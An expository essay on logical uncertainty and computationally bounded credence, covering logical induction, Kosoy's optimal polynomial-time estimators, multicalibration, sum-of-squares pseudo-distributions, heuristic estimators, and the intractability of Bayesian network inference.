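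The time limit on hypotheses plays the same role as the limit on traders. She has to learn from any method of choosing that is fast enough, but may ignore slower ones. The example also assumes that the tests don't happen to fall on favourable digits, which is reasonable only if the digits are hard to predict. As far as Oesterheld and colleagues know, nobody has established whether one can guess the nth digit better than chance in fewer than about n steps.

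The theory also covers decisions in which logical omniscience leads to contradiction. Suppose one option pays 0.5, and another pays 1 if the agent's own program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent who always chose the best option would know in advance what her program would choose. If it was the first option, the second would pay more, so she would choose the second. If it was the second, that option would pay nothing, so she would choose the first. Such an agent therefore cannot exist. Oesterheld and colleagues' agent has to cover the hypothesis that recommends the first option and promises 0.5, a promise that always holds. She must therefore earn at least 0.5 on average, so she learns to choose the first option almost every time.

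Games between reasoners raise similar problems, because each player's best choice depends on what the others will do. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two of their agents can settle into any joint pattern of play that gives each at least what it could secure alone. *Math for AI safety* (2026) suggests using a logical inductor in related games where programs can read one another's code. One such program, FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove within a fixed budget that its opponent will cooperate, so partial progress toward a proof has no effect on its choice. The inductor's price for "the opponent cooperates" would give a program a degree of belief before the proof search finished.

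Bounded inductive rationality shares the main weakness of logical induction, since its conditions concern only the long run. The agent must learn to treat remote binary digits of pi as fair coin flips, but need not do so at the start. It also aims only for the current round's reward, even if its choice affects later rounds. Oesterheld and colleagues don't try to say how best to spend ten hours of computing on a given problem, or at what odds to bet on Goldbach's conjecture, and they argue that no theory could.

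## The view that good beliefs are those that pass every efficient test

Cryptographers often treat a fixed fact as random if no fast program could tell the difference. Some computer scientists have turned this idea into a standard for credences. On this view, a method of assigning credences is good if no polynomial-time test can find a systematic error in its answers. The traders in logical induction are tests of this kind, but they run over an infinite sequence of days. Most other theories test a method on questions drawn at random from a large set.

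### Fixed numbers that look random

Two sources of data are computationally indistinguishable if no polynomial-time program behaves noticeably differently on them. The program gets a sample from one source and outputs 0 or 1. As the problem size k grows, the difference between the two sources in the probability of a 1 must shrink faster than 1/k, 1/k² and every other inverse power of k.

A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random string, called the seed, into a much longer string that no fast program can tell from a random one. A generator that turns 128 bits into a million can output at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ strings of that length, which is a tiny fraction of them. A program with unlimited time could detect this by trying every seed. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a sorting program that uses random choices must run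 almost as fast with pseudorandom ones, because if it ran noticeably slower, timing it would be a fast way to tell the two sources apart.

The time limit is essential. In 1966 Per Martin-Löf defined a random sequence as one that passes every computable test, however slow. No program can produce such a sequence, so the digits of pi aren't random by this definition.

Nobody has proved that pseudorandom generators exist. Their existence depends on whether one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute, but no fast program can reverse them on more than a tiny share of inputs. Most cryptographers believe that one-way functions exist, but this is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, because a problem can be hard in the worst case and still be easy for almost every input.

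### A settled bit that deserves credence one half

*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) uses one-way functions to construct a question whose answer is determined by what the reasoner knows, but for which the best feasible credence is 1/2.

Let f be a one-way function that never gives two inputs the same output. Someone picks two random strings of k bits, x and y, then publishes f(x) and y but keeps x secret. The question is whether x and y both have a 1 in an odd number of places. If x is 1011 and y is 0110, they both have a 1 only in the third place, so the answer is yes.

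The published strings determine the answer, because only one x could have produced f(x). A logically omniscient reasoner would therefore have a credence of 1 or 0. But a reasoner who always answers 1/2 has a squared error of 1/4, and Kosoy proves that no polynomial-time method has a noticeably lower error on average.

Suppose some fast method did noticeably better than always assigning probability 1/2. We could turn it into a guesser by answering "yes" with whatever probability the method gives. This guesser would be right noticeably more than half the time, and Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin proved in 1989 that such a guesser could be used to find x. If it were always right, we could give it f(x) with y = 1000, then 0100, and so on, and each answer would be one bit of x. Their proof shows how to recover x even when many of the guesses are wrong. But recovering x would reverse f, which no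 fast program can do.

This seems to be the clearest case for credence 1/2 in something that is already settled. It depends only on the assumption that f is one-way, not on a feeling that the two answers are symmetrical. No comparable proof is known for remote digits of pi, where the case for credence 1/10 in each possible value still depends on nobody having found a pattern.

### Errors that no test can find

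Kosoy generalises the example to any kind of question that comes in different sizes. For each size k there is a probability distribution over questions, and an estimator has to answer in time polynomial in k. An estimator is an *optimal polynomial-time estimator* if no other estimator with the same resources has a smaller average squared error, apart from a difference that vanishes as k grows.

An almost equivalent condition is that no efficient test can correlate with the estimator's errors. Let P be the estimate, f the true answer (1 for yes, 0 for no), and S any efficient test that takes the question and the estimate and returns a number between −1 and 1. The average of (P − f) × S must approach zero as k grows.

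For example, suppose an estimator always answers 0.5. Half the questions end in a 1, and the answer is "yes" for 70 percent of those and 30 percent of the rest. A test S that returns −1 for questions ending in a 1 and +1 for the others has an average correlation of 0.2 with the error. If we subtract 0.2 × S from each estimate, the estimates become 0.7 for questions ending in a 1 and 0.3 for the others, and the average squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.21.

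This always works. If the correlation is c, subtracting c × S changes the average squared error to

average of (P − f)² − 2c² + c² × (average of S²),

which is lower than before by at least c². An estimator that can't be improved therefore has no errors that an efficient test can detect. Kosoy also proves the converse.

Optimal estimators behave much like ordinary probabilities. They are calibrated, at least for any range of estimates that comes up reasonably often. If two statements can't both be true, adding optimal estimates for each gives an optimal estimate of the probability that one of them is true. Conditional probabilities also work as expected, as long as the condition isn't too rare.

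Kosoy introduces the theory with a bet on whether 7614829, a passing car's licence plate number, is prime. A friend offers ten to one that it isn't. The usual estimate of the probability that a number N is prime, 1/ln N, gives about 6.3 percent. The number isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which raises the estimate by factors of 2, 3/2 and 5/4, to a little over 20 percent. Taking the bet is therefore sensible, although it loses because the number is 271 × 28099. But Kosoy concedes in a footnote that this example doesn't fit the theory. Primality has a polynomial-time test, so an optimal estimator must end up certain about it. To justify 20 percent, we would have to restrict the reasoner to a smaller class of methods than polynomial time.

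### When a best estimate exists

One of Kosoy's theorems guarantees an optimal estimator for every problem of this kind, provided the estimator gets a short hint. The hint can depend on the size of the questions and the time allowed, but not on the particular question. The proof uses the best program of the permitted length as the hint. Finding that program may take far too long, and in some cases no algorithm can find it.

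A second theorem shows that the hint is unnecessary for problems where one can efficiently generate random questions together with their answers, or with estimates that are right on average. The hidden-bit problem is one of these, since one can choose x and y first and then compute f(x). The estimator generates some solved examples, tries all short programs on them, and applies the program with the smallest error to the real question.

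The method uses brute force. With a limit of 1,000 steps per program, it tries all 1,023 programs of at most 9 bits on 6,561 examples each. To consider programs of 100 bits, it would need a limit of about 10³⁰ steps. The theorem shows that the standard can be met in principle, but it doesn't provide a practical way to form beliefs.

If an optimal estimator exists, it is nearly unique. Suppose two optimal estimators differed noticeably. The average of their answers would have a smaller squared error than either, by a quarter of the average squared difference between them. But neither can be improved, so the difference must vanish as the questions get larger. This near-uniqueness is an advantage over Hacking's and Garber's rules. However, the difference vanishes only on average, so the two estimators can still disagree completely about a few questions.

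Some problems have no optimal estimator unless the reasoner gets a hint. Suppose there is only one question of each size, such as whether the 2ᵏth binary digit of pi is 1. One program always answers 1 and another always answers 0, so at every size one of them has no error. An optimal estimator has to do nearly as well as both at every size, so its error must approach zero, which rules out always answering 1/2. If no fast program can find these digits, there is no optimal estimator.

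A logical inductor would handle this sequence more sensibly, because a trader who always bought "the digit is 1" would lose about as often as it won. Kosoy's theory can handle it too if we replace the single question with a random one, for example by asking about a random position between the 2ᵏth and 2ᵏ⁺¹th digits. But the reasoner knows no more about any one digit than before, so it's odd that the change makes such a difference.

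### Auditing a predictor

Research on fairness in machine learning led to a similar standard. In 2018 Ursula Hébert-Johnson, Michael Kim, Omer Reingold and Guy Rothblum introduced *multicalibration*, which requires predictions to be calibrated within every group that a chosen class of efficient tests can pick out. A weaker condition, *multiaccuracy*, requires only that the average prediction in each group match the average outcome.

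We can see the difference by applying these tests to the question of whether a hundred-digit number is prime. Suppose exactly 1 in 230 of these numbers is prime. Then 1 in 115 of the odd ones is prime, and none of the even ones are.

| Predictions | Right on average overall | Calibrated overall | Right on average for odd and for even numbers | Calibrated for odd and for even numbers | Right on average for multiples of 3 |
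|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/230 for every number | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| 3/115 for odd multiples of 3, otherwise 0 | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| 1/115 for odd numbers, 0 for even ones | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 0 for multiples of 2 or 3, otherwise 3/230 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The second row is absurd, because it gives the highest probability to numbers that can't be prime. It still has the right average for odd numbers, because a third of them are multiples of 3. The last row passes every test in the table but fails a test for multiples of 5. If we allow all polynomial-time tests, only predictions very close to 0 and 1 pass, because primality can itself be tested in polynomial time.

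*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) connects these conditions to cryptography. In its example, a medical board audits a program that predicts each patient's chance of surviving for five years. The board receives patients' files with outcomes that are either what really happened or the results of coin tosses weighted by the program's predictions. The program passes if no test in the chosen class can tell the real outcomes from the simulated ones, up to a small tolerance ε.

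The definition applies even if the world is not random. If half the patients were certain to survive and half were certain to die, but no efficient test could distinguish the two groups, then predicting a 1/2 chance of survival for everyone would be the best a limited observer could do. The hidden-bit example has the same structure.

Dwork and colleagues describe four versions of the audit, in which the board has increasing access to the program:

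- It sees only the files and outcomes. Passing is then essentially the same as multiaccuracy.
- It also sees the prediction for each patient. Passing is essentially the same as multicalibration.
- It can ask the program about any patient it likes, including invented ones.
- It can read the program's code.

To construct a program that passes, we can start by predicting 1/2 for everyone and look for a test that tells the outcomes apart. If there is one, we correct the predictions in the direction it indicates, and repeat. By the calculation for Kosoy's estimators, each correction reduces the average squared error by at least ε². The error starts at no more than 1/4, so with a tolerance of ε = 0.1 the process stops within 25 corrections. In the first two versions of the audit, the resulting program is larger than the tests only by a factor of roughly 1/ε², however complicated the world is.

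The last two versions can be much more demanding. A test that can ask the program questions can use the program's answers to easier questions to check its answers to harder ones. Each check may be quick, but a program that passes them all must be able to answer the hardest questions. Dwork and colleagues show, under a plausible assumption about how long it takes to count certain patterns in networks, that such a program sometimes needs far more computing time than any of the tests. An efficient reasoner may therefore be unable to pass every efficient test if the tests can ask her questions.

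Dwork and colleagues point out that a program can pass the audit even if its probabilities are far from the real ones. This is a drawback if the aim is to find out how the world works, but it seems harmless in a theory of rational credence. A credence of 1/2 in a settled bit is always far from the truth, and the theory is meant to explain why it may still be reasonable.

### Credences that short algebra can't refute

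The theories above test a method on many questions, but the computer scientists Boaz Barak and David Steurer describe a kind of bounded belief that applies to a single problem. This kind of belief comes from the sum-of-squares method, an algorithm that looks for contradictions using the fact that a square is never negative.

Suppose a reasoner has credence 1/2 in "yes" for each of three questions, and credence 3/4 that any two of the answers differ. If she writes X, Y and Z for the answers, with 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", then the average of each of XY, YZ and XZ is −1/2. A simple test is to square an expression such as a + bX + cY + dZ and check that its average isn't negative. Her credences give an average of

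a² + ½[(b − c)² + (b − d)² + (c − d)²],

which is never negative, so she passes all tests of this kind.

But no probability distribution could match her credences. Among three yes-or-no answers, either no pairs differ or exactly two do, so the average number of differing pairs is at most two. Her credences imply an average of 3 × 3/4 = 2.25. A bookie could sell her one ticket on each pair, which pays $1 if the two answers differ. She would pay $2.25 for the three tickets and get back at most $2.

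A slightly stronger test detects the mistake. The expression 1 + XY + YZ + XZ is 4 if all the answers agree and 0 otherwise, so it always equals a quarter of its square and can't have a negative average. Her credences give it an average of 1 − 3/2 = −1/2. Its square contains products of up to four answers, so this test has degree 4, while the earlier ones have degree 2.

A *pseudo-distribution* of degree d is a set of credences about small groups of answers that passes every test of degree d. For a fixed d, a computer can, in polynomial time, either find one or show that the problem's constraints contradict each other. With 100 questions, a pseudo-distribution of degree 4 covers about 4 million groups of four, while a truth table has about 10³⁰ rows. Raising the degree makes the reasoner more consistent but takes much more time, as with the belief levels of Chen and colleagues.

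These credences can be reasonable even when they are about something that doesn't exist. Imagine a million people, where a coin toss decides whether each pair are friends. The largest group who are all friends with each other almost certainly has fewer than 40 members. But in 2016, Barak and five colleagues proved that for large networks of n people, low-degree tests can't rule out a group of nearly √n, which for a million would be about 1,000. So a limited reasoner can have a sensible-looking credence that any given person belongs to such a group, even though the network doesn't contain one.

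Pseudo-distributions don't require a stock of questions, since the tests apply to one network at a time. However, very different credences can pass the tests. Someone who treats the three answers above as independent coin tosses passes every test, and so does someone who is certain that all three are "yes". To choose credences for the network, Barak and his colleagues imagined drawing it at random from networks in which somebody had hidden a large group of friends. So this approach also needs a distribution, to choose among the credences that pass the tests.

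### Estimates that respond to arguments

In 2022 Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed another way to estimate a single quantity. Their *heuristic estimator* takes a mathematical expression and a list of arguments, and returns an estimate that can change as the list grows. When no argument connects two quantities, the estimator treats them as independent.

For example, how likely is it that a random hundred-digit number N and the number N + 2 are both prime? If we treat the two as independent, the estimate is 1/230 × 1/230, or about 1 in 53,000. Someone then points out that N and N + 2 are either both odd or both even, which doubles the estimate. A similar argument about divisibility by 3 multiplies it by 3/4. Correcting for all the other primes gives about 1 in 40,000, the figure predicted by G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood's conjecture about such pairs. Nobody has proved the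 conjecture, but it agrees very well with the numbers people have checked.

Estimating from arguments seems closer to how mathematicians form opinions than searching through all short programs. But the estimate depends on which arguments the reasoner has heard, and a dishonest adviser could mention only those that raise it. Christiano and his colleagues listed properties a good estimator should have, including some meant to guard against misleading arguments, and reported that no known candidate had them all.

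A 2024 paper by the same three authors, with Jacob Hilton and Andrea Lincoln, proposed that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. This is Kosoy's condition without the distribution, because the estimator's own arguments replace the efficient tests. It was hard to determine whether particular estimators met this condition, so the authors also considered requiring the errors to average zero over a distribution of expressions, but they found obstacles to this too. Avoiding a distribution of questions is clearly attractive, but nobody has fully managed it yet.

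### What a computation adds

Finzi and colleagues use computational limits to measure information rather than to choose credences. In Claude Shannon's standard theory, a deterministic computation can't add information. But mathematicians learn new things just by reasoning from axioms. This conflict is close to Abramsky's puzzle about the value of a computation.

Their measure asks for the most economical description of some data that a limited observer could use. The observer chooses a program that assigns probabilities to the data within a time limit, and tries to minimise

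length of the program + average number of bits needed to specify the data using its probabilities.

For the best program, the first part is the *epiplexity* of the data, which measures the structure the observer can learn. The second is the *time-bounded entropy*, which measures what still looks random to her.

The generator that turns 128 random bits into a million produces an output with 128 bits of information by Shannon's measure. According to a theorem by Finzi and colleagues, the output's time-bounded entropy for a polynomial-time observer is almost as large as its length, nearly a million bits, while its epiplexity is close to constant. The computation has produced a lot of apparent randomness but almost no structure that the observer can learn.

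This partly answers Abramsky. How much someone learns from a computation depends on what she could have predicted without it, and a computationally limited observer could not have predicted the generator's output. The theory is less informative about how much structure a computation can create. Assuming one-way functions exist, Finzi and colleagues prove that epiplexity can grow without limit, but their proof guarantees only logarithmic growth in the data's length.

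The measure also needs data drawn from a distribution. Suppose we apply it to one particular output of the generator instead of a random one. A short program can contain the 128-bit seed and recreate the whole string quickly, so the total falls from about a million bits to little more than 128. The definition counts this program because it is the best one, even though the observer has no way to find it.

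### A question asked only once

Each of these theories has trouble with a question taken on its own, as Aaronson's account of knowledge did, because some program simply prints the right answer. MacFie (2017) concludes in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* that a theory of uncertainty about mathematics has to evaluate a method on a whole set of questions.

Someone has to choose the set of questions and how often each comes up. MacFie notes that we can't avoid this by judging a method on its worst answer, because then, unless the problem can be solved exactly, the best policy is to answer 1/2 every time. Letting an opponent choose the questions doesn't work either. MacFie cites a result about markets in which sellers price formulas according to whether they are satisfiable. Unless P = NP, polynomial-time buyers can make more than some fixed profit at infinitely many sizes,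 whatever polynomial-time rule the sellers use. Roughly, a buyer can use the pricing rule to find formulas it misprices.

Kosoy proves that an estimator optimal for one distribution of questions remains optimal if we make some questions more common and others rarer, provided that an efficient program can compute the change and the questions we favour weren't too rare to begin with. A reasoner who is optimal for random hundred-digit numbers is therefore also optimal for the odd ones, which make up half of them. But the guarantee weakens as the favoured questions get rarer, and there is no guarantee for a single question.

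Suppose the questions of size k are about random positions among the first 2ᵏ digits of pi. A reasoner has credence 1/10 in a 7 at every position except the 10¹⁰⁰th, where she has credence 0.91. This changes her average squared error by less than 1/2ᵏ, which is too little for any test to detect, so she passes just as easily as someone who has credence 1/10 everywhere.

The natural reply is MacFie's observation that people usually apply the same heuristics to many problems, so it makes sense to evaluate the heuristic rather than each credence. This reply works well for digits of pi. A rule that singles out one position for no reason is a bad rule, even if it does little harm on average, and we could exclude it by preferring simpler rules.

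This view is less helpful for famous conjectures. Gödel discussed the claim that, for every n, at least one digit between the nth and the n²th digit of pi isn't 0. He thought its probability should approach 1 as people checked more cases. The logician George Boolos wondered how anyone could say when it passed 0.999. To answer him with these theories, we would have to decide which other claims to group with this one, and different groups could give different probabilities. MacFie adds that there may be no proof either way, so a bet on the claim might never settle.

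The mathematician Doron Zeilberger imagined an article from around 2100 announcing that Goldbach's conjecture is true with probability greater than 0.99999. MacFie doubts that such a figure would be objective, since two competent mathematicians could place the conjecture in different sets of questions. They could agree on all the evidence and each use a method that passes every efficient test on her chosen set, yet still have different credences in the conjecture.

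## Whether approximation rescues the ideal

Theories based on efficient tests give no definite credence in a single conjecture. One alternative is to return to the ideal reasoner and ask only that limited people come close to her. No program can compute the ideal credences for arithmetic, but much everyday reasoning is simpler than arithmetic. A doctor or a mechanic deals with a finite number of yes-or-no questions, and the ideal credences for those are computable. If a reasoner could approximate them quickly, limits on computing would change her credences only slightly.

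### Too many combinations to list

A complete set of credences about 100 yes-or-no variables assigns a probability to each of the 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of answers. That is too many to store in a table, so the reasoner has to use a shorter representation.

She could keep a list of credences in just the statements she cares about, but she then needs to know whether any probability distribution fits the list. Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou proved in 1988 that this problem is NP-complete. It is NP-hard because a list whose only entry is "F has probability 1" is consistent exactly when some row of the truth table makes F true, so checking lists is at least as hard as satisfiability. It is in NP because of a fact about linear equations: if any distribution fits a list of 50 credences, then so does one that gives positive probability to at most 51 rows, and anyone can quickly check those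 rows and their probabilities. In 1990 Fagin, Halpern and Megiddo extended the result to statements that add or compare probabilities, such as "rain is at least twice as likely as snow".

This makes the advice to reduce one's incoherence harder to follow than it sounds. The distance between a list of credences and the nearest coherent list is zero exactly when the original list is coherent, so a fast way to compute that distance would also decide satisfiability. A reasoner can still repair the conflicts she notices, but if P ≠ NP she has no efficient general method to check whether any remain.

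A Bayesian network guarantees consistency from the start. It is a diagram with arrows running into each variable from its "parents", the variables that directly influence it, and a table of probabilities for each variable. For example, "the grass is wet" might have the parents "it rained" and "the sprinkler was on", and its table would need four numbers, one for each combination of the two. The probability of a complete combination of answers is the product of the relevant entries, one from each table. If no variable has more than three parents, 100 variables need at most 800 numbers. Any choice of these numbers determines a coherent credence in every statement about the variables, but the reasoner still has to calculate each one.

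### A formula inside a network

Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that this is NP-hard. Huggins (2013), in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, gives the essential reason, which is that a network can encode any formula of propositional logic. The formula "(x or y) and (not-x or z)" is small enough to show how:

1. Give x, y and z a variable each, with no parents and a probability of 1/2 of being true.
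2. Add a variable C with parents x and y. Its table gives probability 1 if at least one of them is true and 0 otherwise. Add a variable D in the same way for "not-x or z".
3. Add a variable F with parents C and D, which is true with probability 1 if both are true and 0 otherwise.

The eight combinations of x, y and z are equally likely, and four of them make F true.

| x | y | z |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
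| true | false | true |
| false | true | true |
| false | true | false |

The network therefore gives F a probability of 4/8. If F has n letters, its probability is the number of rows that make it true, divided by 2ⁿ. Finding out whether this probability is above 0 tells us whether F is satisfiable, and finding its exact value counts the rows that make F true. This is why *A randomized approximation algorithm for probabilistic inference on Bayesian belief networks* (Chavez and Cooper, 1990) describes the problem as hard for #P, the class of counting problems.

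The network stays small even when the formula is long. Suppose a formula has 100 letters and 400 clauses of three letters each. If we join the clauses two at a time to keep the tables small, the whole network needs about 4,900 numbers. A reasoner could read all of them in an afternoon and still have no feasible way to find her coherent credence in F, so she is logically uncertain about what that credence is.

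### Close answers are hard too

Perhaps she doesn't need the exact value. Huggins distinguishes two ways in which an estimate V can be close to the true probability p. It has absolute error at most ε if

p − ε ≤ V ≤ p + ε,

and relative error at most ε if

p/(1 + ε) ≤ V ≤ p(1 + ε).

Relative error is the stricter standard for small probabilities. V must be 0 if p is 0 and above 0 if p is, so an estimate of this kind decides satisfiability, however large ε is. In 1996 Dan Roth showed that estimation can be hard even when telling zero from non-zero is easy. Formulas without any "not", for example, are always satisfiable, because they are true when every letter is. For such formulas, and for networks with restricted structures, he proved that estimating the answer to within a factor of 2 to the power n¹⁻ᵉ is NP-hard for every e above 0. With n = 100 and e = 0.1, that factor is about 10¹⁹.

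Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that estimating conditional probabilities to within any fixed absolute error ε below 1/2 is also NP-hard, even though absolute error is a more forgiving standard than relative error.

The reason is that the estimates can guide a search for a row that makes a formula true. For the formula F above, the probability of x given that F is true is 2/4, so with an ε of 0.4 the estimate could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. If it is 0.1, which is below 1/2, we set x to false. Given F and a false x, y is certain to be true, so the estimate for y is at least 0.6, and we set y to true. Either value of z then makes F true.

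This method works for any satisfiable formula. An estimate above 1/2 guarantees that the true probability is above 0, so some row that makes F true also makes this letter true. An estimate of 1/2 or less guarantees that the probability is below 1, so some row that makes F true makes the letter false. After one estimate per letter, we have a complete row and can check whether it makes F true. If it doesn't, F is unsatisfiable.

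Always answering 1/2 guarantees an absolute error of at most 1/2, so the theorem rules out any efficient method with a better guarantee. Dagum and Luby also covered randomised methods that are right with probability above 1/2. Huggins notes that an efficient method of this kind would imply NP ⊆ RP, meaning that a fast randomised algorithm could solve every problem in NP. Specialists think this very unlikely.

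Instead of computing probabilities, a reasoner might look only for the most probable combination of answers that fits her evidence. *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard* (1994) proves that this is also intractable, both in general and under various restrictions on the shape of the network.

### Why sampling fails on rare evidence

These theorems seem to conflict with the familiar fact that simulation estimates probabilities very well. To estimate the probability of F, a computer can toss coins for x, y and z, work out F, and repeat. By a standard bound, about 38,000 repetitions put the estimate within 0.01 of the truth with probability at least 0.999, however many variables F has.

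The hardness result for absolute error concerns conditional probabilities. The obvious way to estimate a conditional probability is to draw samples and discard those that contradict the evidence. If the evidence has a probability of one in a million, getting 38,000 usable samples takes about 38 billion draws. If the evidence consists of fifty independent findings, each with a probability of 1/2, only about one sample in 10¹⁵ is usable.

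This isn't unusual, because Bayesian reasoners are supposed to condition on everything they know, and the more facts they know, the less probable that combination of facts was in advance. For example, a doctor who has noted fifty things about a patient may never have seen that exact combination before, even if each one is common.

*Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks* (Dagum and Chavez, 1993) also describes how the number of samples needed to guarantee a small relative error depends on the probability being estimated. If that probability is zero, no number is enough, and it is NP-hard to find out whether it is zero. A reasoner who hasn't seen the event in a billion samples can't tell whether to stop or go on.

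More sophisticated methods help with some networks. One popular method starts from a combination that fits the evidence and then changes one variable at a time, so it discards no samples. But suppose the evidence is that x and y have the same value. If the process starts with both true, it can never reach both false, because changing either one alone contradicts the evidence.

### Networks that are easy

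Many real networks are unlike those built to encode logical formulas. Suppose 100 variables record whether it rains on each of 100 days, and each day's weather depends only on the day before. To find the probability of rain on the last day, one can work forward a day at a time, keeping only the current day's probability. Evidence about particular days adds little work.

*Treewidth* measures how far a network is from this simple shape. It is roughly the number of other variables one has to track while handling each variable, if one takes them in the best order. The weather network has treewidth 1. The standard exact methods take about n × 2ʷ⁺¹ steps for n yes-or-no variables and treewidth w, if one already knows a good order. For n = 100 and a billion steps a second, the times are as follows.

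| Treewidth | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | under a microsecond |
| 10 | 204,800 | 0.2 milliseconds |
| 20 | 2.1 × 10⁸ | 0.2 seconds |
| 30 | 2.1 × 10¹¹ | about 4 minutes |
| 50 | 2.3 × 10¹⁷ | about 7 years |

Exact Bayesian inference is practical if the network's treewidth is small. When it is large, a better general method probably won't help much. If satisfiability takes exponential time, as most specialists suspect, no method can be much faster than exponential in the treewidth on all networks with large treewidth.

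Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, identify a different kind of easy case. They trace the hardness of approximation to networks that allow conditional probabilities arbitrarily close to 0. Their positive result applies to networks that limit how much a variable's probability can depend on its parents. For each value of each variable, the relevant measure is the ratio of the highest to the lowest probability the variable's table gives that value. If the largest of these ratios grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the network, a randomised algorithm can estimate conditional probabilities with small relative error in polynomial time.

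The algorithm improves on throwing samples away by fixing the evidence in advance, sampling the other variables, and weighting each sample by the probability of the evidence given the sampled values. Suppose a symptom has a probability of two in a million in people with a certain disease and one in a million in everyone else. A method that discards every sample without the symptom keeps only about one in a million. With weights, every sample is usable, and no sample counts more than twice as much as another. The algorithm's efficiency depends on how much the symptom's probability varies, not on how rare the symptom is.

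But the number of findings has to be limited too, because many weak findings can be as hard to use as a few conclusive ones. Suppose a formula has 100 letters and each clause has 200 unreliable witnesses. Each witness says "satisfied" with probability 0.8 if the clause is true and 0.4 if it is false, so no ratio in the tables is above 3. If every witness says "satisfied", a row that makes some clause false has at most 1/2²⁰⁰ of the weight of a row that makes them all true. There are only 2¹⁰⁰ rows, so the false ones together have little weight, and good estimates would again lead us to a row that makes the formula true.

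Huggins calls determinism "the enemy" because inference is easy when the variables are random and gets hard when some of them nearly determine others. This is a particular problem for logical uncertainty. The truth values of a clause's letters completely determine whether the clause is true, so Dagum and Luby's condition excludes the connections that make up logic.

### Learning first and reasoning later

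In *Learning to Reason* (1997), Roni Khardon and Dan Roth proposed to make reasoning easier by changing what the reasoner starts with. Traditionally, she has a long formula that describes the world and must decide whether a statement follows from it, which is coNP-complete. Khardon and Roth instead let her observe the world for a while before asking her any questions.

In the simplest version, she stores a random selection of situations. When someone asks whether a statement always holds, she checks it against each stored situation and answers "yes" if it holds in all of them. Suppose people might ask about a million statements, each of which either always holds or fails in at least 1 percent of situations. With about 2,100 stored situations, she has a 99.9 percent chance of being right about all million statements. She never has to solve a satisfiability problem, because she only checks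 statements in particular situations, which takes hardly any time. Khardon and Roth also found types of knowledge for which deduction from a formula is intractable but a reasoner who builds her own store of examples can answer efficiently.

The guarantee covers only rules that either always hold or fail in at least 1 percent of situations. If a rule fails once in a million situations, she will almost certainly say that it always holds. Observation also can't help her with the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi, because the digit is the same in every situation and no situation she could store would include it.

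Liu's investor, who knows how a company produces its reports but not what a particular report implies, can use a similar method. She simulates the accounting process many times for each possible state of the company and stores the reports. When the real report arrives, she counts how often each state produced an identical report and chooses the action that does best given those counts.

Suppose the company is equally likely to be healthy or in trouble, and the right decision pays 2 while the wrong one pays 1. With ten possible reports, Liu's bound implies that about 2,200 simulations of each state give her a 99 percent chance of finding a rule that earns at least 90 percent of the best possible average payoff. With a thousand possible reports, the figure is about 124,000. If the report is a long document with 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, she will probably never see the real one in her simulations.

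### Restriction or approximation

In a 2011 article, *Bayesian Intractability Is Not an Ailment That Approximation Can Cure*, the cognitive scientists Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij objected to a common defence of Bayesian theories of the mind. Critics had said that the brain can't be doing Bayesian inference because it is intractable, and defenders had replied that the brain only approximates it. Kwisthout and his colleagues answered that approximation is intractable too. They argued that a theory has to specify which problems people can handle, because the limits on those problems make inference feasible.

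This approach has the advantage of being testable. According to one Bayesian theory, for example, we work out other people's goals by finding the combination of goals that best explains their actions. This is hard in general if a person may have many goals at once, but it becomes tractable if the most probable combination is very probable. A supporter of the theory can therefore predict that observers will do well when someone's behaviour has one obvious explanation, and badly when many explanations are about equally good.

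The results above mostly support Kwisthout and his colleagues, since small treewidth, moderate ratios and a small number of possible reports all restrict the problem. But Liu's theorems suggest that the contrast between restriction and approximation is too sharp. The theorem that rules out a fast method of always finding the best action applies even with only two possible reports, because a belief can lie extremely close to the point where the best action changes. Accepting a nearly optimal average doesn't help either if the number of possible reports is unlimited. In the investor's example, ignoring the report and always making the same decision earns an average of 1.5, which is three quarters of what full information would earn. Under an assumption that many cryptographic systems depend on, no efficient method can guarantee a larger fraction of the best possible average for every accounting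 process. The investor's simulations needed both a small number of possible reports and a tolerance for approximate answers.

Liu also points out that theorems like these concern the worst case. They don't imply that any particular company's reports are hard to interpret, and many have structure that makes them easy to interpret.

For the defender of the ideal, it matters where the restriction comes from. If the world has a simple structure, a reasoner who uses it can get close to the ideal, or even reach it. If she instead makes her network tractable by deleting links, her answers may be exactly right for the simplified network, but she has no general way to tell how far they are from the answers for the original. CNRS's *Computational complexity of Bayesian inference* concludes from the hardness results that the only option is to simplify the problem, and it counts generic sampling methods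 as a simplification. That is sensible advice for an engineer, but simplifying a problem does not guarantee nearly the same answer.

### Two reasoners in conversation

Talking to another Bayesian seems to make a Bayesian's task harder, because she has to reason about the other's beliefs as well as her own. In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved that two Bayesians with the same prior (the same credences before either has any evidence) can't "agree to disagree". If each knows the other's current estimate of some quantity, knows that the other knows this, and so on, the two estimates must be equal.

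Suppose Bob thinks there is a 5 percent chance that useful quantum computers will exist by 2050, and Alice tells him she thinks it is 90 percent. If both are ideal Bayesians with a common prior, she should expect Bob's new estimate to be 90 percent on average. In an ordinary argument, she might hope only for a polite concession to 10 or 15 percent.

Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), asked whether limits on communication and computation could explain why real people go on disagreeing. He had expected they would, but found them less of an obstacle than they seem. If Alice and Bob take turns announcing their estimates, they need only about 1/(δε²) messages to bring them within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = δ = 0.1, this is around 1,000 messages. The number doesn't depend on how much they know.

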